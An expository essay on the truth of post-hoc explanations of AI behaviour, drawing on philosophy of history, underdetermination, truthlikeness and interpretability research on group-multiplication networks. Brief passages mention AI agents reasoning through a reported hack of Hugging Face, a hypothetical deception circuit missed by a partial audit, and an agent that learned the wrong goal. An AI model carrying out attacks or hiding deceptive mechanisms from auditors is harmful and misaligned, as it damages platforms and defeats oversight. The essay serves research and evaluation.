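# The truth of post-hoc explanations of AI behaviour when several fit the evidence

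## What does an after-the-fact explanation of an AI system's behaviour claim?

A post-hoc explanation of an AI system is an account of how or why the system did something, given after the system has finished training or has acted. Researchers give such accounts when they examine the inside of a network to find out how it adds numbers, and investigators give them when they want to know why an AI agent broke a rule. Most are explanatory narratives, which combine claims about the system's internal workings with claims about its outputs or goals into a single answer. Long before neural networks existed, philosophers asked whether similar explanations in history and the natural sciences can be true, and how anyone could tell when a different explanation fits the same observations.

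### Networks, traces and interventions

People need these explanations because of how engineers build AI systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights; the largest networks have trillions of them. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, which predicts the next word or word-fragment of a text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the one that actually came next. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, point out that people therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns.

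A network computes in layers, and each layer consists of many small units, or neurons. A unit takes the numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of $\sigma$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −4, and $b = 0$. Inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 2, so the activation is 2. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −2 and the activation is 0. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

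A circuit is a set of units or larger components in the network, together with the connections between them, that supposedly produces a given behaviour. One well-known circuit explains how a small language model continues a repeated sequence. After the text A B C A B, the natural next item is C. One component of the model copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C also carries the information that B came before. A second component, working at the final B, matches that B to the copied information at C and raises the probability of C as the next item. Researchers tested this account with interventions, in which they deliberately changed activations and observed the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues report that switching off components of the second type made the model worse at using earlier parts of its text.

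Other explanations start from the trace, the visible record of a system's outputs, actions and written reasoning. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read those steps without examining the network's internals. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), the researchers who investigated the July 2026 hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, worked from transcripts in which AI agents reasoned about how to carry out the attack.

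### What "post hoc" adds

A programmer who wrote a spam filter with the rule "block any message containing the word *lottery*" can explain a blocked message by pointing to the rule. Nobody wrote the rule in a trained network, so anyone explaining its behaviour has to reconstruct one. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) contrasts two approaches. Some designers restrict the model itself, $h^*$, to forms that a person can follow. A post-hoc method leaves $h^*$ as it is and looks for a second function, $p^*$, that approximates it in a form people can understand. Because $p^*$ is a separate function, it can misrepresent $h^*$.

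Whatever the model makes predictions about is a third thing, separate from both. A post-hoc explanation of the model's behaviour is true or false of the model, not of this third thing. Someone could perfectly explain a network that forecasts storms very well, and the explanation could still be wrong as an account of how storms form. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly accurate explanation of it don't show that the model works the way the storm does.

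### The kinds of claim in an explanation

Suppose that someone asks a language model which city lies further north, Rome or New York, and the model correctly answers "Rome". A researcher examines the model and offers this explanation:

> Unit 212 had a higher activation for "Rome" than for "New York". The model's written reasoning contained the word "latitude". The difference in unit 212 caused the answer "Rome", and it mattered more than how often the two names occur in the training text. The model answered by comparing the latitudes of the two cities.

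The statements about unit 212's activation and about the word "latitude" are single claims, and anyone with access to the model can check each one separately. They can check the activation by running the question again and reading the number. Some researchers already evaluate explanations claim by claim. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), which deals with a language model's accounts of medical forecasts, borrows a method that scores long factual texts by splitting them into atomic claims and verifying each one.

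A single statement can make several claims. If the researcher had written "unit 212 is the latitude unit", she or he would have been claiming at least three things: that the unit is more active for northern cities than for southern ones, that it stays quiet on unrelated inputs, and that changing it changes the model's answers about latitude. These are roughly Barez and colleagues' conditions for saying that a neuron corresponds to a concept. Many neurons fail them because they respond to several unrelated concepts.

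The statement that the difference in unit 212 caused the answer is a connecting claim, and so is the statement that it mattered more than the frequency of the names. Reading activations cannot settle either claim, because unit 212 might be high for "Rome" and play no part in the answer. An intervention provides stronger evidence. While the model processes "Rome", the researcher can force unit 212 to the value it normally has for "Cairo" and see whether the answer changes to "New York". If it does, the unit was necessary for the answer, at least in that run. To show that the unit was sufficient, the researcher would have to keep it as it was, replace the activations everywhere else with those from another run, and find that the model still answers "Rome". The claim that the unit mattered more than the frequency of the names is harder to test, since it requires intervening on each of the two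 supposed causes and comparing the effects on a common scale.

"The model answered by comparing the latitudes of the two cities" is the narrative thesis, the overall point that organises the explanation's claims. It is why the explanation mentions unit 212 and not thousands of other units. Because comparing latitudes is a general procedure, the thesis also has implications beyond the individual claims, such as for Turin and Boston, about which the researcher has reported nothing. The thesis could be false even if both individual claims are true, for instance if unit 212 responds to European cities and the word "latitude" in the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. Philosophers of history disagree about whether such a thesis can be true or false in the same sense as the claims it organises.

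Readers will also assume, though the text doesn't say so, that the explanation leaves out nothing important. They would feel misled to learn that forty other units had pushed just as hard towards "Rome". Taken strictly, this implicit claim is usually false. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In their hypothetical example of the harm this can do, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and reports that the model has none, although such a circuit could sit in the other 70 per cent. They recommend stating the limits of the search in the claim itself, for example by reporting that no deception circuit turned up among the tenth of the components and connections that scored highest for importance.

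### Truth, support, usefulness and persuasion

The Rome explanation is true if the model did compare latitudes and unit 212 did play the part described, whether or not anyone checks. A check supports the explanation only if it could have counted against it, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) traces to the philosophers of science Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. Some popular methods fail this condition because they produce the same explanation of a network after someone has replaced its weights with random numbers, so the explanation cannot be about anything the network learned.

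Researchers more often speak of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. In principle this sounds like truth, though it comes in degrees. In practice, researchers can only assess faithfulness by scoring explanations on tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different things, so their results can vary across tasks and models. A high faithfulness score is therefore best treated as support for an explanation, and the strength of that support depends on the quality of the test.

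Usefulness has its own measure. Barez and colleagues propose to ask people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation, and to subtract:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people correctly guess the model's answers on new pairs of cities 60 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent of the time with it, its utility is 0.25. A false explanation can score well. "The model always picks the European city" would help people predict many answers even if the model actually compares latitudes. A complete printout of the weights and activations contains no falsehood but would help almost nobody. Oh defends post-hoc methods on related grounds, arguing that approximations can give scientific understanding if their limits are acknowledged and they are tested empirically.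 That may well be right about understanding, but it leaves open whether the approximations are true.

Whether an explanation persuades depends on its readers as well as on the model. Computer scientists call this property plausibility, and a fluent, coherent explanation can be highly plausible while missing the computations that produced the output. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports an experiment on models that could rely on a shortcut, a cue that tends to accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. The training methods tried to improve the models through their explanations. More plausible explanations did not reliably go with better behaviour or with less reliance on the shortcut, so judging the models by how sensible their explanations looked would sometimes have meant picking the wrong ones. The training methods also had no clear overall effect on faithfulness,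 which the experiment measured using six different ways of producing explanations.

### When the evidence fits more than one explanation

The checks that support one explanation may also support a competitor equally well. Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits two or more incompatible explanations equally well. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends exactly $10 on apples, at $1 each, and oranges, at $2 each. This rules out six oranges, which would cost $12, but leaves four possible baskets containing both fruits: one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two.

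This differs from having too little evidence so far. A person who has read half of the receipt need only read the other half. But if a person knows only the total, counting the change a hundred times makes the $10 more certain without helping to tell which of the four baskets is the right one. That takes another kind of evidence, such as a look into the bag, and there may be none if the family has eaten the fruit and lost the receipt. Philosophers also discuss a stricter case, in which even all possible evidence would fail to distinguish two theories.

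A neural network seems easier to investigate than the eaten fruit, because researchers can read its activations, change them and run the same input again. But Barez and colleagues conclude that competing explanations can still fit everything observed, even after extensive reverse-engineering and many interventions. Some explanations only appear to compete. One researcher may describe a circuit broadly and another connection by connection, and both descriptions can be true. Explanations are rivals when they concern the same behaviour at the same level of detail and cannot all be true.

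The rival explanations "the model picks the European city" and "the model compares latitudes" both predict the answer "Rome". Both also predict the right answer for Paris or Chicago, Turin or Boston, and Madrid or Washington, since the European city in each pair lies further north. Testing a thousand more pairs of that sort would not show which explanation is false. Testing Athens or Montreal would, because Montreal lies further north and a model that picks the European city would wrongly answer "Athens".

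The same thing happened with a real agent, described by Levine, that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. Anyone who watched it in training could have explained each success by saying that it was going for the coin. Every further level of the same design would have confirmed that explanation, which failed only when the coin was somewhere else. Researchers currently cannot predict which of two such behaviours a network will learn, so they find out by watching it in new situations. Levine lists as an open problem how likely training is to produce "move right" instead of "go to the coin" in a one-dimensional version of the game. The answer is unknown for ordinary finite networks, even those with just two units in the hidden layer.

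## Can every claim in an explanation be true and the explanation still fail?

Someone watching the coin-collecting agent in training could have accurately recorded that the agent moved right, that it touched the coin and that the level ended. But the explanation connecting these facts, that the agent was trying to reach the coin, was false. Philosophers of history had already asked how this can happen. Louis Mink (1978), in *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument*, addressed the question by comparing two ways of writing about the past.

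### Chronicles, narratives and shuffled sentences

A chronicle, in Mink's sense, lists events in order of time and connects them only with "and then". Logically it is a conjunction, a string of statements with "and" between them:

$$C = s_1 \land s_2 \land \dots \land s_n$$

A chronicle, which lists events by date, is true if and only if every statement in it is true. A narrative contains a chronicle but adds other relations, such as that one event was a response to another, that a plan failed, or that a policy gave way to circumstances. The historian claims that these relations held and that they fitted together as the narrative presents them. A reader can therefore check every dated event in the history of a war, find no mistake, and still not know whether the historian is right about why the war broke out.

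Mink thought that evidence can settle whether one event caused another, just as it can settle whether an event took place. But he thought historians have no rules for combining many relations of different kinds into one account, and no accepted procedure for confirming or rejecting the combination. He considered this problem inseparable from the question of why two histories don't simply add up to a longer one. He held that even when all the facts are established, a historian still has to understand them "in an act of judgment which manages to hold them together" (quoted in La Greca, *Historical Narrative as Performative Structuration*).

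In *Narrative logic*, Frank Ankersmit (1981) offered a test of the difference. Someone puts the sentences of a narrative in an arbitrary order and changes the pronouns and words such as "then" and "before" so that every sentence stays true. The new text makes the same true statements as the old one. Readers still prefer the original, but they would have no reason to if a narrative were only a conjunction, since "A and B" is true in exactly the same cases as "B and A".

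A reductionist, Ankersmit's name for someone who holds that narratives are nothing but conjunctions, can reply that a patient reader could recover the original from the jumble, so the order was only a convenience. Ankersmit answers that if the jumbled sentences allow several reconstructions, so do the original's sentences, and nobody could claim to understand a book without trying every permutation of its sentences. If they allow only one, the original has something that all the other orderings lack and that the bare sentences don't supply. The reductionist might add a rule for ordering the sentences, but the rule would have to specify roughly what kind of event comes before what other kind, and Ankersmit thinks that this is already a small narrative.

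Shuffling the sentences changes the meaning of some texts more than others. The explanation of why a model answered "Rome" would lose very little if a reader learned first that the model compared latitudes, then that the difference in unit 212 caused the answer, and last that unit 212 had a higher activation for "Rome", because the explanation states its connecting claims outright. In "The researcher switched off unit 212. The model answered 'New York'", however, the order of the sentences implies a cause that neither sentence states, and shuffling removes that implication. Ankersmit's test is therefore a good way to find out how much an author has left for the order of the sentences to imply.

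### Writing the connections out

This gives the reductionist a better reply than either of those Ankersmit considers. Wherever a narrative implies a connection, write it out as a further statement, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on, and do the same with the narrative thesis, $t$:

$$N = s_1 \land \dots \land s_n \land r_1 \land \dots \land r_m \land t$$

The order of the sentences no longer matters, and the whole is true if every part is.

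This works logically, and it removes some of the mystery from Mink's argument, since he accepted that people can test relations one at a time. But it works by broadening what counts as "every claim". True single claims don't guarantee that the connecting claims are true, and even together they don't guarantee the thesis. For example, unit 212 could have caused the answer "Rome" by responding to European cities.

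The thesis is hard to infer from the other claims because it usually describes the same events in new terms. Chiel van den Akker argues in *Knowledge and Narrative* that this redescription gives a historical narrative its unity. Mink borrowed an example of the problem from the philosopher Arthur Danto, who imagined a chronicler recording everything at the moment it happens. On 28 December 1856, this chronicler could have recorded the birth of a boy but not the birth of the twenty-eighth president of the United States, even though that description is true.

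The enlarged conjunction also needs a statement that nothing else important contributed. Ankersmit discusses two short biographies of William Joyce, the wartime broadcaster known as Lord Haw-Haw, that the philosopher J. L. Gorman had compared. Both consisted entirely of true statements, but one suggested that the court had condemned Joyce unjustly and the other that he deserved to hang. Gorman called the biographies incompatible. Ankersmit replied that only their verdicts are incompatible, and he seems to be right, because true statements can't contradict one another and a reader could therefore merge the two biographies into a longer one. The biographies conflict only if each biographer also implies that the reader now knows everything relevant to judging Joyce.

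Mink's argument shows that someone can verify everything an author wrote about the parts and still learn little about how the parts work together, either because the author never wrote that down or because nobody knows how to test it. It doesn't show that a narrative has a kind of truth that no list of statements could capture. Mink believed there is no test for the combination. Historians can't rerun the French Revolution with one cause removed. But researchers can run a small neural network on every possible input in a couple of seconds, so small networks are a good place to find out whether his pessimism extends beyond history.

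### A network that multiplies permutations

Three teams have studied the same kind of small network and given different accounts of how it works. Its task comes from group theory. Five books in slots 1 to 5 on a shelf can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so there are 120 ways of rearranging them, called permutations, including the one that leaves every book in place. Carrying out one permutation and then another has the same effect as a single permutation, called their product. The product can depend on the order. Swapping the books in slots 1 and 2, and then those in slots 2 and 3, turns ABCDE into BCADE, but making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE.

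A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, where $(xy)z$ always equals $x(yz)$, one element leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations form a group called $S_5$. The product $xy$ means applying $y$ first and then $x$.

The network receives $x$ and $y$ and has to pick their product out of the 120 candidates. It gets no description of what the permutations do, only an arbitrary label for each. Every hidden unit $i$ has three lists of 120 numbers: $l_i$ for the left input, $r_i$ for the right input and $u_i$ for the candidates. The network's score for a candidate $z$ is

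$$f(z \mid x, y) = c(z) + \sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,l_i(x) + r_i(y)\,]$$

where ReLU is the usual name for the function that turns negative sums into zero, and $c(z)$ is a constant for each candidate. The candidate with the highest score is the answer. These lists are a perfect chronicle of the network, since they fix everything that it will ever do, and a reader could go through all of them without finding out how it multiplies permutations.

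### Representations or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained the lists in terms of representations. A representation replaces each permutation $x$ with a matrix $\rho(x)$, a square grid of numbers that stands for a movement of some space. Multiplying the matrices mirrors multiplying the permutations, so $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. With four books, the movements can be the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. If its corners are numbered 1 to 4, each of the 24 permutations matches the one movement that rearranges the corners in the same way. Five books need a shape whose five corners are all equally far apart, which requires four dimensions.

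This representation is irreducible, which means that no smaller part of the space, such as a line or plane through the centre, stays in place under all the movements. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. Another of the seven, the sign representation, replaces each permutation with 1 if it takes an even number of swaps to produce and −1 if it takes an odd number.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(xy)$, and compares the result with every candidate by computing

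$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1})$$

Here $z^{-1}$ is the inverse of $z$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $z$ is the right answer, $xyz^{-1}$ leaves everything where it is, and the trace is at its largest. For the five-cornered shape, the trace equals the number of books that stay in place, minus one, so the right candidate gets 4 and a wrong one gets at most 2. This procedure provably finds the product, as Levine points out, but the claim that trained networks carry it out is an empirical finding.

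The evidence for the empirical part was good. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the traces for two representations, the five-cornered one and the sign, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. Replacing the real scores with those traces lowered the loss on the test inputs by 70 per cent. The input lists could have varied in up to 120 independent ways but varied in only 17, the number the two representations require. Deleting the parts of the weights and activations that the explanation relied on destroyed the network's performance.

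In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same set-up and arrived at a different explanation, which starts from subgroups, the smaller groups inside a group. The 24 permutations that leave the book in slot 5 where it is form a subgroup, because carrying out two of them in a row also leaves that book in place. Following each of the 24 with a swap of slots 5 and 2 gives the 24 permutations that move the book to slot 2. The sets made by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element are called the subgroup's cosets. This subgroup has five, one for each slot in which the book can end up. The fixed element can also come first, and those cosets sort the permutations by which slot's book they move to slot 5.

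Almost every unit that Stander and colleagues looked at had lists with only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. In one of their worked examples, the value for $y$ depends on where $y$ puts the book from slot 5, and the value for $x$ depends on where $x$ finds the book that it moves to slot 1:

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l(x)$, if $x$ moves the book in this slot to slot 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
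| $r(y)$, if $y$ moves the book in slot 5 to this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two values cancel exactly when $y$ puts the book where $x$ will pick it up, so that $xy$ takes it from slot 5 to slot 1. If $y$ puts it in slot 2 and $x$ moves the book in slot 2 to slot 1, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If $x$ instead leaves the book in slot 1 where it is, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2, so the unit is active and the book from slot 5 can't have ended up in slot 1. The unit's output list then favours the 96 candidates that don't put it there over the 24 that do. Since ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, a second unit with the opposite signs has to cover the cases the first one misses. There are 25 combinations of starting and final slots, and the units for all of them together single out one permutation.

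Stander and colleagues wrote that they had "completely" reverse engineered the network. They also wrote that Chughtai and colleagues had studied exactly the same model and setting and reached completely different conclusions. They took this as a sign of how hard it is to be confident about any explanation of a network, even for a problem that mathematicians understand thoroughly.

### How the units combine

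In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 such networks and found that both teams were right about the individual units. In every network, each unit's lists came from a single irreducible representation and were constant on cosets. Neither pattern implies the other. The trace, for instance, comes from a single representation but isn't constant on cosets, and many lists that are constant on cosets mix several representations.

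Neither team had shown how the units together produce the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues had attributed the matrix multiplication to the ReLU units without explaining how units that add two numbers and set negative sums to zero could multiply anything. Many possible lists cancel whenever the product belongs to the chosen coset, but some of them would also nearly cancel on many other inputs, making the network bad, and the coset account did not explain why training avoided those. Stander and colleagues had also said little about the output lists, except that they are lower on the coset than elsewhere, and had not mentioned the constants $c(z)$, which turned out to be large.

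Wu and colleagues proposed a more specific account. Take the corners of the four-dimensional shape, as arrows from its centre, and one fixed direction $d$. For each ordered pair of corners $p$ and $q$, the network has a unit, or several that add up to one, with the lists

$$l(x) = p \cdot \rho(x)d, \qquad r(y) = -\,d \cdot \rho(y)q, \qquad u(z) = -\,p \cdot \rho(z)q$$

The dot product of two arrows is large when they point the same way and negative when they point more than 90 degrees apart. Both earlier findings follow from these formulas. All three lists come from the one representation $\rho$, and because a permutation only moves the corners among themselves, $l(x)$ and $r(y)$ can each take only five values, one per coset.

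Five corners make 25 pairs. Adding up the 25 contributions gives a score that depends on the inputs and the candidate only through the single permutation $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{p,\,q} \big(p \cdot \rho(g)q\big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}[\,d \cdot (p - q)\,]$$

If $z$ is the right answer, $g$ leaves every corner where it is. The terms in which $p$ and $q$ are the same corner are zero because $p - q$ is zero. In the others, $p$ and $q$ point away from each other, so their dot product is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the term raise the score. A wrong candidate moves some corner $q$ onto a different corner $p$. Their dot product is then large and positive, so the term lowers that candidate's score.

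The account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks had learned the five-cornered representation far more often than another four-dimensional one. The other one needs at least ten corners, so a full set of units for it needs 100 pairs instead of 25.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a computer program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program works in four steps:

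1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network, one that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it computes a margin $M$, by which the right answer is certain to beat every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It computes a distance $D$, the most that the differences between the real and the idealised network could take away from that lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which $M > D$. On those, the real network must be right.

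If $M$ is 6 and $D$ is 4, the right answer still wins by at least 2. If $D$ is 9, the program can't rule out a mistake, so it doesn't count the pair, even though the network may well get it right. A false explanation leads to a low count, because its idealised network is unlike the real one, but it cannot produce a false guarantee.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations gives a perfect result without any explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore also wanted the program to be faster than that, because they thought a real understanding of the network should save work. With their own account, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, because the idealised network has the same margin for every pair and a single run is enough to compute it.

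When tested on every pair, the 100 networks were right essentially all the time. The lower bound on accuracy derived from the coset account was 0 per cent for every network. The bound from the new account averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with a bound of zero didn't have the structure that the account describes, because the direction $d$ varied from unit to unit or some pairs of corners had no unit. On the 55 per cent of networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

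The 91.7 per cent figure shows that, in the networks that have the structure, the structure is nearly enough to account for their accuracy. It doesn't estimate how often Wu and colleagues' account will be right, because they identified the defects by examining networks that had already failed the test. On the permutations of four objects, 48 per cent of the networks didn't fit their account, and on the even permutations of five objects, 78 per cent didn't.

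All 100 networks had both of the patterns that the earlier teams had found in individual units, but only 55 combined their units in the way that Wu and colleagues describe. Someone could have verified every claim about every unit without learning which networks combined them that way. This is the gap Mink describes between the statements and the whole, in a system small enough for people to inspect completely. But the test did distinguish the two groups, so his further claim that nobody can confirm or reject a combination doesn't hold for these networks.

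The coset account's bound of zero is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Its idealised networks did favour the right answers, but by a smaller margin than the possible error from substituting them for the real networks. Wu and colleagues trained extra networks without the constants $c(z)$ to give the account a better chance, and the bound was still empty. They nevertheless warn against treating an empty bound as strong evidence against an explanation. The program must use the worst case for whatever an explanation leaves open, and they may have made that case worse than necessary when they turned an informal account into exact code. A high bound is hard to get by luck, but an empty one may mean only that the explanation is vague or was badly translated into code.

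### Interventions that any explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues had supported their coset account with interventions, and all the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add hours on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group of hours are the whole group and the one containing only zero. The group therefore has no useful cosets, so the coset account can't be true of these networks. The table gives average accuracy over 128 networks of each kind.

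| Intervention | Permutations of five objects | Clock with 53 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right inputs' lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the left list only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 0 | 97.8% | 76.90% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |

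The clock networks had trained for less time and the noise harmed them more, but every intervention pushed both kinds of network in the same direction. Some of these results were certain in advance. For example, swapping the two inputs' lists is bound to ruin any network for permutations, because the order of the permutations matters. Different results could have exposed a bad explanation, but these results give the coset account little support because they are much the same when it is false.

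### False or incomplete

An explanation made up of true claims can fail in two ways. It can be incomplete, in which case adding to it will repair it, or it can be false as a whole, in which case the missing facts force its author to take back the thesis. Ankersmit's example of an incomplete explanation is a history of seventeenth-century natural law that describes the views of the jurist Hugo Grotius correctly but fails to bring out the Stoic character of the whole tradition, which Ankersmit regards as the central fact about it. Another chapter would fix that. The claim that the coin-collecting agent was going for the coin belongs to an explanation that was false as a whole, because no addition could save the claim once people had watched the agent walk past a coin that lay elsewhere.

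The coset explanation was incomplete for the 55 networks that fit Wu and colleagues' account. The new account still includes the cosets, as a consequence of how permutations move the corners, so Stander and colleagues would only have to withdraw the word "completely". The coset explanation would be false for the clock with 53 hours. Wu and colleagues' account is false for the other 45 networks, where it describes units that don't exist or a direction that the units don't share.

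Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is harder to classify because of its middle step, the claim that the network multiplies the matrices. If this means that researchers can find the product in the network, the claim has good support, since Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrix $\rho(xy)$ from the hidden units' activations. If it means that the network first computes the product and then compares it with the candidates, it may well be wrong, since Wu and colleagues' formula has no separate stage of that kind. Wu and colleagues describe the step as unexplained but don't call it false.

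The claims "it computes with representations" and "it computes with cosets" can therefore both be true of one network. They seemed incompatible until researchers understood how the units worked together.

Theory has only partly answered that question. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified network that squares its sums instead of applying ReLU and trains on every possible pair. It proves that, from almost any random starting point, each unit settles on a single irreducible representation, along with its complex conjugate where the two differ. It also proves that the unit's three lists become aligned in a fixed way, which Wu and colleagues had already observed in their trained networks. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, such as the hours on a clock, the paper also proves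 that the units spread evenly over the available representations, so that their errors cancel and a kind of majority vote gives the right answer. It has no such proof for groups like $S_5$, where order does matter.

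## Can an explanation be true if some of its claims are false?

If an explanation is a conjunction of its claims, one false claim makes the whole explanation false. Suppose the explanation of why the model answered "Rome" was right about everything except unit 212's activation, which the researcher gave as 3.1 when it was 3.0. By this rule, the explanation is as false as it would be if the model had never compared latitudes.

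The rule is especially hard on long explanations. If one contains 20 claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, and the claims are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 are true is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If the 20 claims are independent, the researcher would need to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each to have a 95 per cent chance of getting everything right. If they all rest on the same measurement, they may be either all true or all false, and the whole explanation then has the same 95 per cent chance of being true as each claim. At the other extreme, exactly one of the 20 is always false, and the explanation has no chance of being entirely true. Whenever each claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the researcher should expect one false claim on average, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.

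In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some must be mistaken. The author has good reasons for each statement, and also for thinking that at least one is false, because long books nearly always contain mistakes. But these beliefs can't all be true. One response is to deny that if it is reasonable to believe A and reasonable to believe B, it must also be reasonable to believe "A and B", since each added claim brings a little more risk of error. Another is to speak only of probabilities, since a 95 per cent probability for each claim is consistent with a 36 per cent probability that all of them are true.

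Both responses allow an author to claim less. If the 20 claims are independent, the statement "at least 18 of these are true" has a 92 per cent chance of being true. But counting true claims gives an error in the first decimal place of an activation the same weight as a mistake about what the model was doing. To judge which of two flawed explanations is better, we need a measure of how close each is to the truth.

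### Popper's definition

The solar system has eight planets, so "there are nine" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion" (*Truthlikeness*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001). The philosopher Karl Popper needed to define closeness to the truth because he expected most scientific theories to turn out false and still wanted to say that science makes progress.

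Popper looked at everything that follows logically from a theory $A$ and divided these consequences into the true ones, $A_T$, and the false ones, $A_F$. By his definition, $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ if

$$B_T \subseteq A_T \quad \text{and} \quad A_F \subseteq B_F$$

and at least one of the two pairs of sets is not equal. In other words, $A$ has every true consequence that $B$ has and no false consequence that $B$ lacks, and it does better than $B$ in at least one of these respects.

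In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose, for example, that the day is hot, rainy and windy. Theory $A$ describes it as cold, rainy and windy, and theory $B$ as cold, dry and still. $A$ seems closer to the truth because it is right about the rain and wind. But "it is cold and rainy" is a false consequence of $A$ that $B$ lacks. $B$ also has a true consequence that $A$ lacks, "if it is cold, it is dry", because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever the part after "if" is false.

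The general proof uses the same two tricks. Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are both false and that $A$ is closer to the truth than $B$ by Popper's definition. Since $A$ is false, it has some false consequence $f$.

1. If $A$ has a true consequence $t$ that $B$ lacks, then "$f$ and $t$" follows from $A$ and is false. $A$ has no false consequences that $B$ lacks, so "$f$ and $t$" follows from $B$ as well. But then $t$ follows from $B$, which contradicts the assumption.
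2. If $B$ has a false consequence $g$ that $A$ lacks, then "if $f$, then $g$" follows from $B$ and is true, because $f$ is false. $A$ has all of $B$'s true consequences, so this one follows from $A$ too. Since $f$ also follows from $A$, so does $g$, which is again a contradiction.

Comparing only the true consequences of theories, as Popper was tempted to do, is a poor way to judge which theory is closer to the truth. Any claim added to a false theory would bring it closer, unless the claim already followed from the theory. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would rank as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". A researcher who had found one mistake in an explanation of an AI's behaviour could, by this measure, improve the explanation by inventing further claims.

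### Counting errors

Tichý proposed listing basic facts and counting how many of them a theory gets wrong. If the day is hot, rainy and windy, "cold, rainy, windy" has one error and "cold, dry, still" has three. For a statement that leaves some of the facts open, one can average the errors over all the possibilities it allows. "It is hot or dry" is true of this day, but the six kinds of weather it allows have 1.5 errors on average. "Hot, rainy and still" is false but has only one error. By this measure, a detailed explanation with a mistake can be closer to the truth than a vague one with none.

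Miller objected that the count depends on the choice of basic facts. He defined two new weather terms. A day is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither. Anyone who knows whether a day is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary can describe the same eight kinds of weather.

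| Weather | Errors | In Miller's vocabulary | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

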